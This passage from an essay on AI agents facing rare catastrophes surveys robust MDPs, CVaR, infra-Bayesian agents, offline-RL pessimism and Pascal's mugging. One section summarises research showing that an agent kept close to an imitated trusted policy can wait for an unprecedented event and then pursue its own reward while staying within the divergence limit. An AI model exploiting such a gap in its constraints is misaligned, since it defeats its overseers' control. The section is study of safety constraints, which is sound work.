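where the first term is a normal stage and the second a failure. The solution is n − d, which gives 8 at the start. In the harder version, the adversary fixes the failures in advance and the agent doesn't see them. Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard in general, although it takes only polynomial time if the rewards are uncertain and the transition probabilities are not.

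One experiment tested the easier version on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day and 20 on a rush day, and rush days occur at random. The shop pays a penalty for unmet demand and a cost for holding stock. The experiment ran 100,000 simulations for each of three rush probabilities. A planner that allowed for a suitable number of rushes, such as the expected number, did about as well as one that knew the true probability. Planners that prepared for no rushes or for a rush every day did worse.

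This is encouraging, but choosing a suitable number required knowing how often rushes occur, and setting a prior would require much the same knowledge. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If one faulty power supply can stop all ten stages, a limit of two failures excludes the case that matters, in which all ten stop at once.

Limiting the number of failures makes an agent less cautious about repeated setbacks, but it helps much less with traps, where one catastrophe is enough to make a policy look worthless. Suppose the first failure in the ten-stage job ends it, so that later stages pay nothing. The adversary can then reduce the total to 0 with one failure at stage one, so the planner refuses the job even with D = 1. Yet the job would still pay 7.6 on average with a 5 percent failure rate, although refusing is more reasonable here than before, since 23 percent of runs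 would pay less than 5.

### Coupling the actions within a state

In a broader type of set, called s-rectangular, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows why this matters with an example. One action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and a second action has these probabilities swapped. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start.

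Suppose p could be anything from 0 to 1. An (s, a)-rectangular set lets the adversary choose a different p for each action, so it can make both actions lead to the bad state, which no single p allows, and every policy scores 0. If both actions must share the same p, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is.

The agent has to toss the coin to get this benefit, because the adversary can defeat either action if it knows which one the agent will take. Randomizing may be unacceptable in practice. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, point out that randomizing between medical treatments raises liability questions, and that a self-driving car that behaves differently in identical situations is hard to predict and certify.

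Ruling out randomization makes planning with a limited number of failures much harder. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with only two stages and one uncertain reward, although an efficient algorithm can guarantee nearly a fifth of the best worst-case reward. With more stages and more uncertain rewards, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of it unless P = NP. If two transition distributions can differ from their nominal values, even deciding whether some policy has a worst-case reward above zero is NP-hard, and this is close to deciding whether the agent can avoid ruin.

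Planning with s-rectangular sets is easier. Ho and colleagues solve problems with several common types of these sets orders of magnitude faster than commercial software does, often with only a logarithmic factor more computation than an ordinary Markov decision process needs. But these sets don't help with the ten-stage job, because each stage is a different state and the adversary can still make all ten fail.

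### Fitting the set to the decision

A set can also be too large because of how the designer builds it from data. The usual method draws a region around the observed frequencies that should contain the true probabilities with, say, 95 percent confidence. For S states, A actions and n observations of an action in a state, the standard radius is

√((2/n) × ln(S × A × 2^S / δ)),

where the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With 20 states, two actions, 100 observations and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.64. The adversary can therefore move 32 percent of the probability to the worst next state. After 100 safe presses of a switch, the robot would still have to plan for a 32 percent chance of fire.

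Most of this caution is unnecessary. Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that such a region protects every possible policy at once against errors in every direction, whereas the agent follows only one policy and needs protection only against errors that overestimate that policy's value. If fire is the only outcome that matters, 100 safe presses rule out a fire probability above 6.5 percent, even after the same correction for 40 combinations of state and action.

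Their algorithm starts with a Bayesian posterior over the transition probabilities. It guesses the state values, builds a small set that is safe for those values, and computes the best robust policy for that set. If the set isn't safe for the policy's state values, the algorithm adds them to the values the set must cover and repeats. It might never finish, so they suggest falling back on ordinary Bayesian regions after a fixed number of rounds.

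Petrik and Russell tested how often a policy earned less than its guaranteed value. A 95 percent guarantee should fail about 5 percent of the time. For one action with five possible next states, the new method failed at that rate, while ordinary regions, Bayesian or not, never failed. The new method also gave tighter guarantees in two larger problems, RiverSwim (a standard test of exploration) and a model of population control, but its guarantees never failed there, so it was still too cautious. In an earlier version, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) reported guarantees for the population model that were almost twice as tight as those from Bayesian regions. They attribute the remaining caution partly to rectangularity and partly to adding up the chances of error across all the states.

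### Choosing among equally robust policies

Maximin can also rate very different policies as equally good. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two ways of trying to reach a rewarding state. At each attempt, the first succeeds with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and the second with probability 2ξ. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither ever succeeds, so maximin ranks them equally, even though the second is better whenever ξ is above 0. At ξ = 0.1, with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the expected total reward is about 1.4 for the first and 2.5 for the second.

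Abate and colleagues propose choosing a "best-effort" policy from among the most robust ones, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under some. Such a policy can often be found by running the planner a second time, considering only the most robust policies and assuming the best model instead of the worst. In a grid with 10,000 squares, a widely used program chose the best-effort action in 21 to 85 percent of squares, depending mainly on the order in which the programmer listed the actions. The second run raised this to 100 percent and increased the total time from about 50 seconds to about 55.

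There is little reason not to break ties this way, since it doesn't lower the worst-case value. It matters especially when the set includes a disaster that no policy can prevent, because maximin then ranks all policies equally. But it only affects exact ties. The ten-stage job has a worst case of 0 and the alternative has a worst case of 5, so the planner still refuses the job.

### Averaging the worst cases

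Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. At level α, it is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches 0. García and Fernández describe a different compromise, which Heger proposed in 1994. It ignores returns so low that they occur with a probability below α. CVaR still takes into account the severity of a disaster whose probability is just below α, while Heger's rule ignores the disaster however severe it is.

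CVaR is also a form of maximin. It equals the worst expected value an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The ambiguity set is therefore centered on a probability distribution that the designer has to supply.

The table compares scores for the ten-stage job, with a 5 percent failure rate for each stage.

| Rule | Stages fail independently | All ten fail together |
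|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| CVaR at 5%, over whole runs | 7.7 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5%, at each stage | 0 | 0 |
| At most two failures | 8 | 8 |
| Rectangular maximin | 0 | 0 |

CVaR over whole runs is the only rule here that accepts the job when failures are independent and refuses it when they come together. A limit of two failures accepts the job in both cases, though 5 percent of runs in the second column earn no reward. The benefit of CVaR disappears if the planner applies it at each stage, as in the third row. The worst 5 percent of every stage is then a failure, so the job scores 0 again. Planning over whole runs takes more computation, because the best next action can depend on the rewards so far.

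A designer can also apply CVaR to the agent's hypotheses, averaging a policy's value over the worst fraction α of the prior. For the switch, this changes the break-even weight from g/(g + ℓ) to

α × g/(g + ℓ).

With L = 100, the robot ordinarily presses when the catastrophe hypothesis has a weight below 0.4 percent. At α = 0.1 the limit falls to 0.04 percent, which is equivalent to giving every catastrophe hypothesis ten times its actual weight. The rule seems sensible for a designer who thinks the prior may understate dangers by up to a factor of ten. Unlike maximin, it needs no cutoff to keep a sufficiently improbable catastrophe from changing the decision.

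### Infra-Bayesian agents

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't describe their world completely. It combines averaging with maximin. An incomplete hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions instead of one. The designer can also combine hypotheses in two ways. An ordinary mixture gives them weights, and the agent averages over them. A "Knightian" mixture, named after the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, has no weights, and the agent plans for the worst member.

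The update rule is unusual because maximin agents that update in the obvious way can abandon their own plans. Suppose a warning lamp is lit on half of all days. The robot has a choice only on those days, when it can press a switch or earn 0.3 by leaving the switch alone. The set contains two models.

| Model | Lamp lit, press | Lamp lit, leave | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

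Before seeing the lamp, the robot compares plans by their worst cases. Pressing the switch when the lamp is lit is worth 0.5 under A and 0.4 under B, so its worst case is 0.4. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.65 under A but only 0.15 under B, so the robot plans to press. But if it then sees the lit lamp and ignores days when the lamp is dark, pressing has a worst case of 0 and not pressing has a worst case of 0.3, so the robot changes its plan and leaves the switch alone.

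An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by recording, for each model, the value it expected from the possibilities that observation has ruled out. Here it adds 0.5 to model A for the ruled-out dark days, and it still presses. The agent is consistent, but it isn't always as cautious as "worst case" suggests. It takes an action that earns nothing under one of its models, because that model predicted a high reward on a dark day.

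Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this type, the one that planned for the worse kind of world in their slot-machine experiment. It had ordinary weights for which arm paid better, but none for whether the world was risky. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its results were identical to those of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior, and nobody had to estimate how common risky worlds were. But its regret was high when most worlds were safe.

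In another experiment, an unknown and possibly hostile process reset each arm's chance of giving a reward at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4 per pull. It would do so even if the first arm did better for a very long time, because a hostile process could be making that arm look good only to lower its chance once the agent switched. If the process isn't hostile and the chances stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent gets 0.3 less per pull, on average, than it would from the first arm, and this never improves. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would choose the same arm, so the experiment illustrates the rule more than it shows an advantage.

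The agent works only for problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no state that carries over from one choice to the next. It can't represent a trap in the strict sense, because nothing it does changes its later options. Work on extending it to problems with several steps is in progress.

### Failures the designer hasn't seen

All these methods need a set of models that includes the real danger but not every imaginable one. Designers usually start with a roughly correct model and allow for errors around it. This works well for a machine whose failures are on record. For unprecedented catastrophes it is close to circular, because the designer would need experience of the failures the agent is supposed to avoid. García and Fernández mention a related method that learns the risk of each state from experience, so it has to repeatedly visit error states such as helicopter crashes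 and bankruptcies.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) makes a similar objection to methods that tolerate a limited distance between the model and the real environment. It notes that these methods typically need a good approximation everywhere, but realistic approximations are often good only in particular regions. An agent entering a new situation is likely to be leaving the region where its model is good.

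The distance used to define a set of models can exclude a catastrophe without anyone noticing. Suppose the data contain no fires, so the nominal model gives fire a probability of 0. Ho and colleagues discuss sets based on two similar measures, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Burg entropy. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, no model in the set can give fire a positive probability, however large the set is. With the Burg entropy, a set of radius 0.05 allows a fire probability of up to 4.9 percent. The sum of absolute differences allows up to 2.5 percent at the same radius. Petrik and Russell made the standard regions in their experiments less cautious by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. That is reasonable in a test problem where most transitions are impossible, but in a factory it would give an unseen fire zero weight.

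If nobody has tried an action, the data don't exclude any model of what it does. Maximin then assumes the worst, so the agent never tries the action and the set of models never shrinks. Learning from a fixed dataset raises the same difficulty, and *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) recommends pessimism there too. A robust agent can thus be reckless about rare failures of familiar actions and paralyzed by unfamiliar ones.

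### Choosing the set's size and shape

The designer should first choose the shape of the set by asking which failures share a cause. A gas leak that makes every switch in the building dangerous should be included as a single model. Widening the range for each switch separately would also cover the leak, but it would add many models in which unrelated things fail together. For independent failures, it is better to limit how many can occur in any one model. The set should explicitly include every catastrophe the designer can name, even if it doesn't appear in the data, unless there is a good reason to think it impossible.

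It also helps to enlarge the set until the decision changes. The ten-stage job remains worth taking as long as the set allows at most four failures. For the two production lines, the critical fire probability was 0.81 percent a day. Ruling out a higher probability with 95 percent confidence takes about 370 days of running both lines without a fire. Even with a better way of drawing the set, the robot can get such a record only by taking the risk, unless another factory with the same wiring already has one.

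Finally, the designer can compare how often the guarantee fails with how often it should. Petrik and Russell's RiverSwim test found no failures in 100 simulated datasets. A guarantee that fails 5 percent of the time would have only a 0.6 percent chance of that result, so it is good evidence that their set was too large. But a guarantee against catastrophe may need to fail no more than once in 10,000 deployments. A set of exactly the right size would then have a 99 percent chance of no failures in 100 trials, so the same result would be little evidence that the set was too large.

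## Pessimism about actions missing from the data

Designers often can't let an agent experiment before they deploy it. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards that people or other agents produced. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that most practical problems are of this kind, because experiments are often unsafe, illegal or costly. But the record may lack many possible actions. The usual remedy is pessimism. The less data the record contains about an action, the more pessimism lowers its estimated value.

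Without pessimism, errors in the estimates don't cancel out, because the agent picks whichever action looks best. Suppose the factory has ten switches that nobody has ever pressed. Each would earn 0.3 a day, but the robot's estimate for each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. There is an 84 percent chance that at least one switch looks better than the first production line, which earns 0.5. A robot that learns as it works would press the switch, earn 0.3 and correct its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction. The error also spreads to other estimates, because the learner computes the value of each action partly from its estimates for later actions.

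### The lower confidence bound

The simplest pessimistic rule picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound:

estimated reward − α × uncertainty.

The designer chooses α. Suppose the record contains 400 days with only the first line running, averaging 0.5 a day, and four days with both running, averaging 0.8. If the uncertainty after n days is 1/√n, it is 0.05 for one line and 0.5 for both. At α = 1 the scores are 0.45 and 0.3, so the robot runs one line. At α = 0.5 they are 0.475 and 0.55, so it runs both. An optimistic learner would add the uncertainty instead of subtracting it, and would run both at either α.

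This penalty depends on the number of trials, but not on how bad an unseen result could be. At α = 1, nine days averaging 0.8 would be enough for the robot to run both lines. If running both carries a 1 percent daily chance of fire, 91 percent of nine-day records would contain no fire. The uncertainty should therefore grow with the range of possible rewards. If a day's reward could be anywhere from −100 to 1, both uncertainties become 101 times larger, and the robot needs 357 such days instead of nine.

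Yin and colleagues describe a less cautious formula that uses the variance of outcomes in the record, plus a term proportional to 1/n. If the record contains no fires, its variance doesn't reflect the risk of fire, so only the 1/n term protects against it.

### Where the designer applies the penalty

Pessimistic value iteration works backward from the last step and subtracts the uncertainty from each action's value. A method that learns a model of the world can instead subtract the uncertainty from the rewards in simulated runs, usually measuring it by how much several models disagree. Designers can also keep the policy close to the one that produced the data, for example by allowing only the actions recorded in each situation.

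Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, prove that this last rule is a form of maximin. The corresponding ambiguity set contains models in which every unrecorded action leads to a state with the lowest possible reward forever, so the rule treats every such action as a trap. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.99, each one has a total value of −100. A penalty on rewards is milder, because a large enough imagined reward can outweigh it.

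### What the record can guarantee

The main argument for pessimism is that it works with less complete data. A learner that picks the best-looking policy has good guarantees if the data cover every reachable situation and every action available there. For such guarantees, a pessimistic learner needs the data to cover only what one optimal policy would do.

Let C be the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes an action in some situation and how often the recorded policy did. According to Yin and colleagues, the best possible guarantee limits the shortfall from the optimal policy to an amount proportional to

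√(H³SC/n),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and n the number of recorded episodes. If the recorded workers took a crucial action a tenth as often as the optimal policy would, C is at least 10. The same guarantee then takes at least ten times as many episodes as it would if the workers had followed the optimal policy. If they never took the action, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

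Yin and colleagues mention a mediocre doctor who always gives certain patients the same treatment. Even unlimited records from this doctor might not reveal the best treatment. Yin and colleagues still recommend pessimism in healthcare, because a treatment that looks effective in limited data may be unsafe. This seems reasonable, but it means the agent will also overlook any better treatment the doctor never gave these patients.

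### Fixed policies and policies with a memory

Most offline methods produce a fixed policy, which chooses actions based only on the current situation. Ghosh and colleagues proved that such a policy, however pessimistic, can do far worse than one that adapts. Their proof works roughly as follows.

Suppose the robot is in the middle of a corridor, with an exit 10 steps away at one end and a dead end 10 steps away at the other. The record doesn't show which end has the exit, and each step carries a penalty of 1. A robot with a memory walks to the right end and, if it finds no exit, walks 20 steps back to the left end. It reaches the exit in 10 or 30 steps, for an average of 20.

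A robot with a fixed policy has to choose by position alone. If it always goes right and the exit is on the left, it never gets out. It can avoid this only by randomizing. If it tosses a coin at every step and turns back at the dead end, it needs 300 steps on average. Ghosh and colleagues prove that when the exit is n steps away, no fixed policy can average fewer than n²/2 steps, whereas the robot with a memory averages 2n. At n = 1,000, that is at least 500,000 steps compared with 2,000.

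This is more an argument for memory than against pessimism. A robot with a memory that plans for the worst case would also search one end and then the other, because that takes at most 30 steps.

Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues show a problem with the penalty itself. An agent had to leave a room with four doors, using a picture that indicated which one was unlocked. A pessimistic agent sometimes stood still, because each useful direction scored badly on one of its value estimates while standing still scored neutral on all of them. An adaptive agent could often get out even when only one of its estimates was right. In a maze game, after training on 1,000 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 79 percent of new ones and the pessimistic agent solved 75 percent. The gains on standard robot-control tests were minor, perhaps because the records used in those tests rarely leave several distinct possibilities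 open.

### Offline learning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues removed the penalty. They first considered a slot machine with two arms, where the data cover only an arm that pays out half the time. A pessimistic agent with a large enough penalty never pulls the other arm. A Bayesian agent without a penalty tries the other arm briefly, then keeps to whichever does better. The Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the pessimistic one when the other arm was worse, and much more when it was better.

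Their agent for larger problems, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the world on the recorded data. It uses imagined runs, each in a single model, to train a policy with memory. These runs often last 64 to 512 steps, while most earlier methods stop after 1 to 20. At the end of a run, the agent adds a guess about all later rewards, and these guesses are a major source of overestimation. Longer runs give the guess less weight. With γ at 0.99, it is weighted at 95 percent after five steps but only 8 percent after 256. To limit model errors, NEUBAY stops a run once the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

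Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robots. The table compares its average scores with those of the strongest conservative method they cite for each group of datasets. In the last two rows, the comparison is only with methods that learn a world model.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
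| Handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best average score so far on seven datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behavior, 5 of 7 with medium-quality behavior and moderate coverage of alternatives, and only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behavior and little coverage. These results show that an agent can do well without a penalty, but not that removing the penalty is generally better.

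Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects. A small penalty barely changed the average score on the first group of tasks, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one narrow dataset from a hopping robot, but penalties worsened performance in the mazes.

### The dispute over conservatism

In a September 2026 position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that offline training should prepare an agent to keep learning if it will do so after deployment. The agent should have a memory, keep some chance of trying uncertain actions, and be able to correct its mistakes. They warn that later training may never recover an action that offline training has almost ruled out. For example, if the initial policy gives an action a probability of one in a million, the agent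 has only a 0.1 percent chance of taking it even once in 1,000 tries.

The paper also presents the case for conservatism. Value estimates for actions missing from the data are unreliable, so keeping the policy close to the data stabilizes learning, and this also suits high-stakes uses. Others argue that offline training should only provide a stable starting point and leave adaptation to later training. Ni and colleagues reply that long imagined runs can also control overestimation, and that later training may not overcome the limits of a narrow starting policy. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary.

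The reply about overestimation is only partly convincing, because NEUBAY was weakest on narrow records, where an agent has to extrapolate most. The point about later training seems stronger, but it assumes that the later training will happen.

### When a wrong trial can't be undone

In all these experiments, the agent can recover. The robot can walk back along the corridor, the slot machine player can pull again, and a simulated robot that falls over starts a new episode.

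Suppose the dead end is instead a shaft that destroys the robot. Any policy that is sure to reach one end now has a 50 percent chance of destroying the robot. A policy with a memory can still do as well as the best fixed policy, since it can ignore what it remembers, but it can do no better, because the robot finds out which end has the shaft only by falling in. Memory helps again if the robot can feel a draft two steps before the shaft, because it can then turn back and remember to go the other way.

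We can learn less about such cases from the experiments with NEUBAY. Ni and colleagues give the agent a rule that identifies which events end an episode, whereas a robot facing an unfamiliar switch has no such rule. In a set of 100 equally weighted models, a catastrophe hypothesis also can't have a weight between zero and 1 percent, although 0.4 percent was enough to stop the robot at L = 100. If the record contains no fires, fire may well have no weight in the models.

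Ni and colleagues also chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common practice, including for the conservative methods they compare NEUBAY with, but it is impossible where a single failed test can't be undone. They advise designers to restore the penalty in safety-critical uses.

The position paper proposes judging agents by their total reward over several episodes. This would favor agents that learn from their mistakes, but a disaster in the first episode would make an agent lose only that episode's reward unless the effects carried over to later episodes. A test for permanent harm would therefore need to include these lasting effects.

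The guarantee for pessimism doesn't depend on the agent recovering from its trials, so it still holds when mistakes are permanent. The agent also still misses opportunities. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a strong penalty on actions that might do permanent harm and weaken it for actions the agent can undo. But the data can't show which unrecorded actions are reversible, so the designer needs to learn this from another source.

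### The limits of staying close to an imitated policy

When mistakes are permanent, a designer may try to make an agent safe by keeping it close to a trusted person's policy, but usually has only an imitation of that policy, learned from records. Cohen and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to a Bayesian imitation and still act very differently from the person.

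Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose a trusted operator never presses the switch, but the imitation presses it with probability 0.5 percent. KL(operator ‖ imitation) is only 0.005, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has KL(agent ‖ imitation) of zero and presses the switch about once in 200 opportunities. But KL(agent ‖ operator) is infinite, because the agent does something the operator never does.

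Imitating the operator also leaves open how the agent will act in new situations. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, each model of the operator has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the operator will seek the agent's reward. If the counterpart's extra rule takes 20 bits to describe, the counterpart has about a millionth of the original model's weight until the event.

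An agent that waits for the event and then behaves like the twin therefore accumulates at most about 20 bits of divergence, however long it continues. Over a million steps, this averages 0.00002 bits per step, so a limit on the average would hardly restrict the agent. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total for this reason. In their experiment with a language model that learned to stay silent, they lengthened the conversations but kept both limits on the total the same. Empty replies remained about as frequent under the tighter limit and became more frequent under the looser one.

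Other measures of closeness can be worse. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would let the agent press the switch 1 percent of the time even if the imitation were perfect. A finite limit on KL divergence from a perfect imitation would rule this out.

The theorem concerns an idealized imitator, but it exposes a conflict with the position paper. Ni and colleagues want offline training to leave some probability on unfamiliar actions so that the agent can discover better ones, but Cohen and colleagues show how an agent that seeks a flawed reward can exploit that probability. Occasionally trying something new helps the robot get out of the corridor with a dead end. If the corridor has a shaft, it would be better to give such actions no probability and have the robot ask a mentor which way to go.

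## Agents steered by claims of disaster that cannot be checked

So far, the robot's fears have come from its prior or its records, but they can also come from other people. Suppose a stranger at the factory gate tells the robot that the whole region will be destroyed unless it hands over a crate of spare parts. The robot can't check this, and a Bayesian agent has to give the claim some weight because it isn't impossible. Losing the crate costs 0.01. If p is the probability that handing it over prevents a disaster, and L is the loss the disaster would cause, the robot should comply if

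p × L > 0.01.

At a probability of one in a million, the robot refuses if L is 1,000 and complies if L is 100,000, even though the evidence is the same. A stranger who knows how the robot decides can get the crate just by describing a worse disaster.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Adding a caret gives 3^^^3, a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

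A universal prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, however large the world it describes. Adding another up-arrow to the number of lives at stake takes only a few bits but raises the stakes by far more than those halvings can offset. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), uses smaller numbers. If the stranger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, one can reply that the full story takes more than 332 bits to specify, so its weight is below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the expected benefit is small. The same reply fails for a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), because the story would have to take around 10¹⁰⁰ bits to specify and it clearly takes far fewer.

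In *Pascal's mugging*, Nick Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger could and would keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days minus the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

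Pascal seems to go wrong when he accepts a single probability for promises of every size, before he does any arithmetic. Earlier in the dialogue, he says that the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. Once the probability is fixed, the mugger only has to make the promise large enough.

### Expected values that never settle

An agent with a universal prior faces this problem even without a mugger, because the prior already gives some probability to every such story. Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, with such a prior and a computable utility function, expected utilities converge only if the utility function is bounded.

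1. For each number j, take the largest output that any of the first j computer programs produces on a given input. Call it B(j). For any function that a computer can calculate, B(j) exceeds it infinitely often.
2. For each j, construct a world that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and then produces an outcome whose utility, positive or negative, has a magnitude of at least B(j).
3. The prior weight of this world may be tiny, but it is above a limit that a computer can calculate. Infinitely often, B(j) is so large that weight times utility has a magnitude of at least 1.
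4. The expected utility is a sum with infinitely many of these terms, so it doesn't converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), also by de Blanc, extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing. If there is a limit to how good things can get but no limit to how bad they can get, the expected utility of every policy is minus infinity or undefined. The robot then can't compare keeping the crate with giving it up, even if no stranger has come to the gate.

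De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. A designer could admit fewer hypotheses, choose a utility function that no computer can calculate, or make utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. The simplest is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges.

### What a bound on losses achieves

Bounding the loss lets the robot decide, but it may still decide to comply. If it treats every loss above 1,000 as a loss of 1,000, it refuses when it gives the stranger's claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true, but with a bound of 100,000 it complies. It complies whenever the probability it gives the claim is more than 0.01 divided by the bound.

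Petra Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives an example that works if the bound on utility is high enough. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a coin toss. Heads brings a vast number of happy planets, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of torture. The chance of getting even one head in 20 million tosses is extremely small, but the prize is so large that an agent that maximizes expected utility accepts every time. Humanity then almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

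Designers also have reasons to set the bound high. In the earlier example, the Golden Handcuffs agent needed a possible loss of about 1.1 billion to guard against a catastrophe that takes 20 bits to describe. At that setting, a probability of one in 100 billion is enough to justify giving up the crate. The agent's mentor may prevent this the first time, since handing over crates to strangers would be unprecedented, but the agent will have a precedent if the mentor ever gives in.

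A low bound makes the robot indifferent to how much worse a large disaster gets. Suppose a fire that burns the neighborhood already reaches the bound of 1,000. The robot then prefers a gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of burning down the whole city and a 0.1 percent chance of no damage to burning only the neighborhood for certain, because it values the gamble at −999 and the smaller fire at −1,000. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) consider this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible.

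They also show that improbable stories can still determine what an agent with bounded utility does. In their example, life in Utopia is excellent and, according to its historians, always has been. A policy that modestly benefits everyone alive adds almost no utility, because the world is already close to the maximum value. The agent may therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past, even though such a conspiracy is very unlikely.

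A bound on utility also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that utility must also be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference. If the robot gets 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button on day t and nothing if it never presses, waiting one more day is always better.

### Agents that plan for the worst

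A maximin agent is easier to steer than one that weighs probabilities. Suppose the stranger threatens a loss of only 1, and the robot thinks the threat has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. An agent that maximizes expected value would pay at most 0.000001 to avoid it. If the threat is in a maximin agent's ambiguity set, and no other model in the set makes paying dangerous, the agent would pay up to 1.

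The agent's only protection is therefore the limit on which models enter the set, but a designer who wants to guard against real catastrophes has to include improbable models. In the earlier example of Cohen and Hutter's agent, the total weight of the excluded worlds had to be below about 10⁻⁷, so the set would include a claim with a weight of 10⁻⁶. If handing over the crate is also unprecedented, both options have a pessimistic value of zero and the agent asks its mentor. Asking is probably the right response to such a claim, but a maximin agent without a mentor could not do it.

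### Making larger claims less probable

Another defense is to lower the prior weight of a claim as its stakes rise. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a "leverage penalty" and credits the rationale to the economist Robin Hanson. Only a few people can be in a position to control the fate of N others, so the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is roughly proportional to 1/N.

If the robot gives a claim about a loss of L a weight of 0.001/L, the expected loss is 0.001 whatever L is, so the robot keeps the crate. The stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. To change the robot's decision, the stranger has to produce evidence that is more than ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

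Yudkowsky's main objection is that such a penalty can make an agent ignore evidence. Even if the mugger opened a fiery gap in the sky, someone who started with a probability of one in a googolplex would still need around 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to believe the mugger, far more than anyone could take in during a lifetime. They would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that humanity could someday create a googolplex of people.

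A partial reply is that if the gap in the sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is telling the truth, seeing it multiplies the expected benefit of paying by a billion, so the person pays. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence and hardly at all on the number of lives the mugger names. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning "a bit suspicious", since the person pays while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying, but he knows of no better prior. The prior also needs the usual penalty for complexity, because with the leverage penalty alone, every possible number of lives adds about the same amount to the expected value, and the sum still doesn't converge.

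The penalty doesn't rule out ordinary large stakes. Yudkowsky estimates that people on Earth, who might affect 10⁸⁰ future lives, would have a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being in that position. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around a room.

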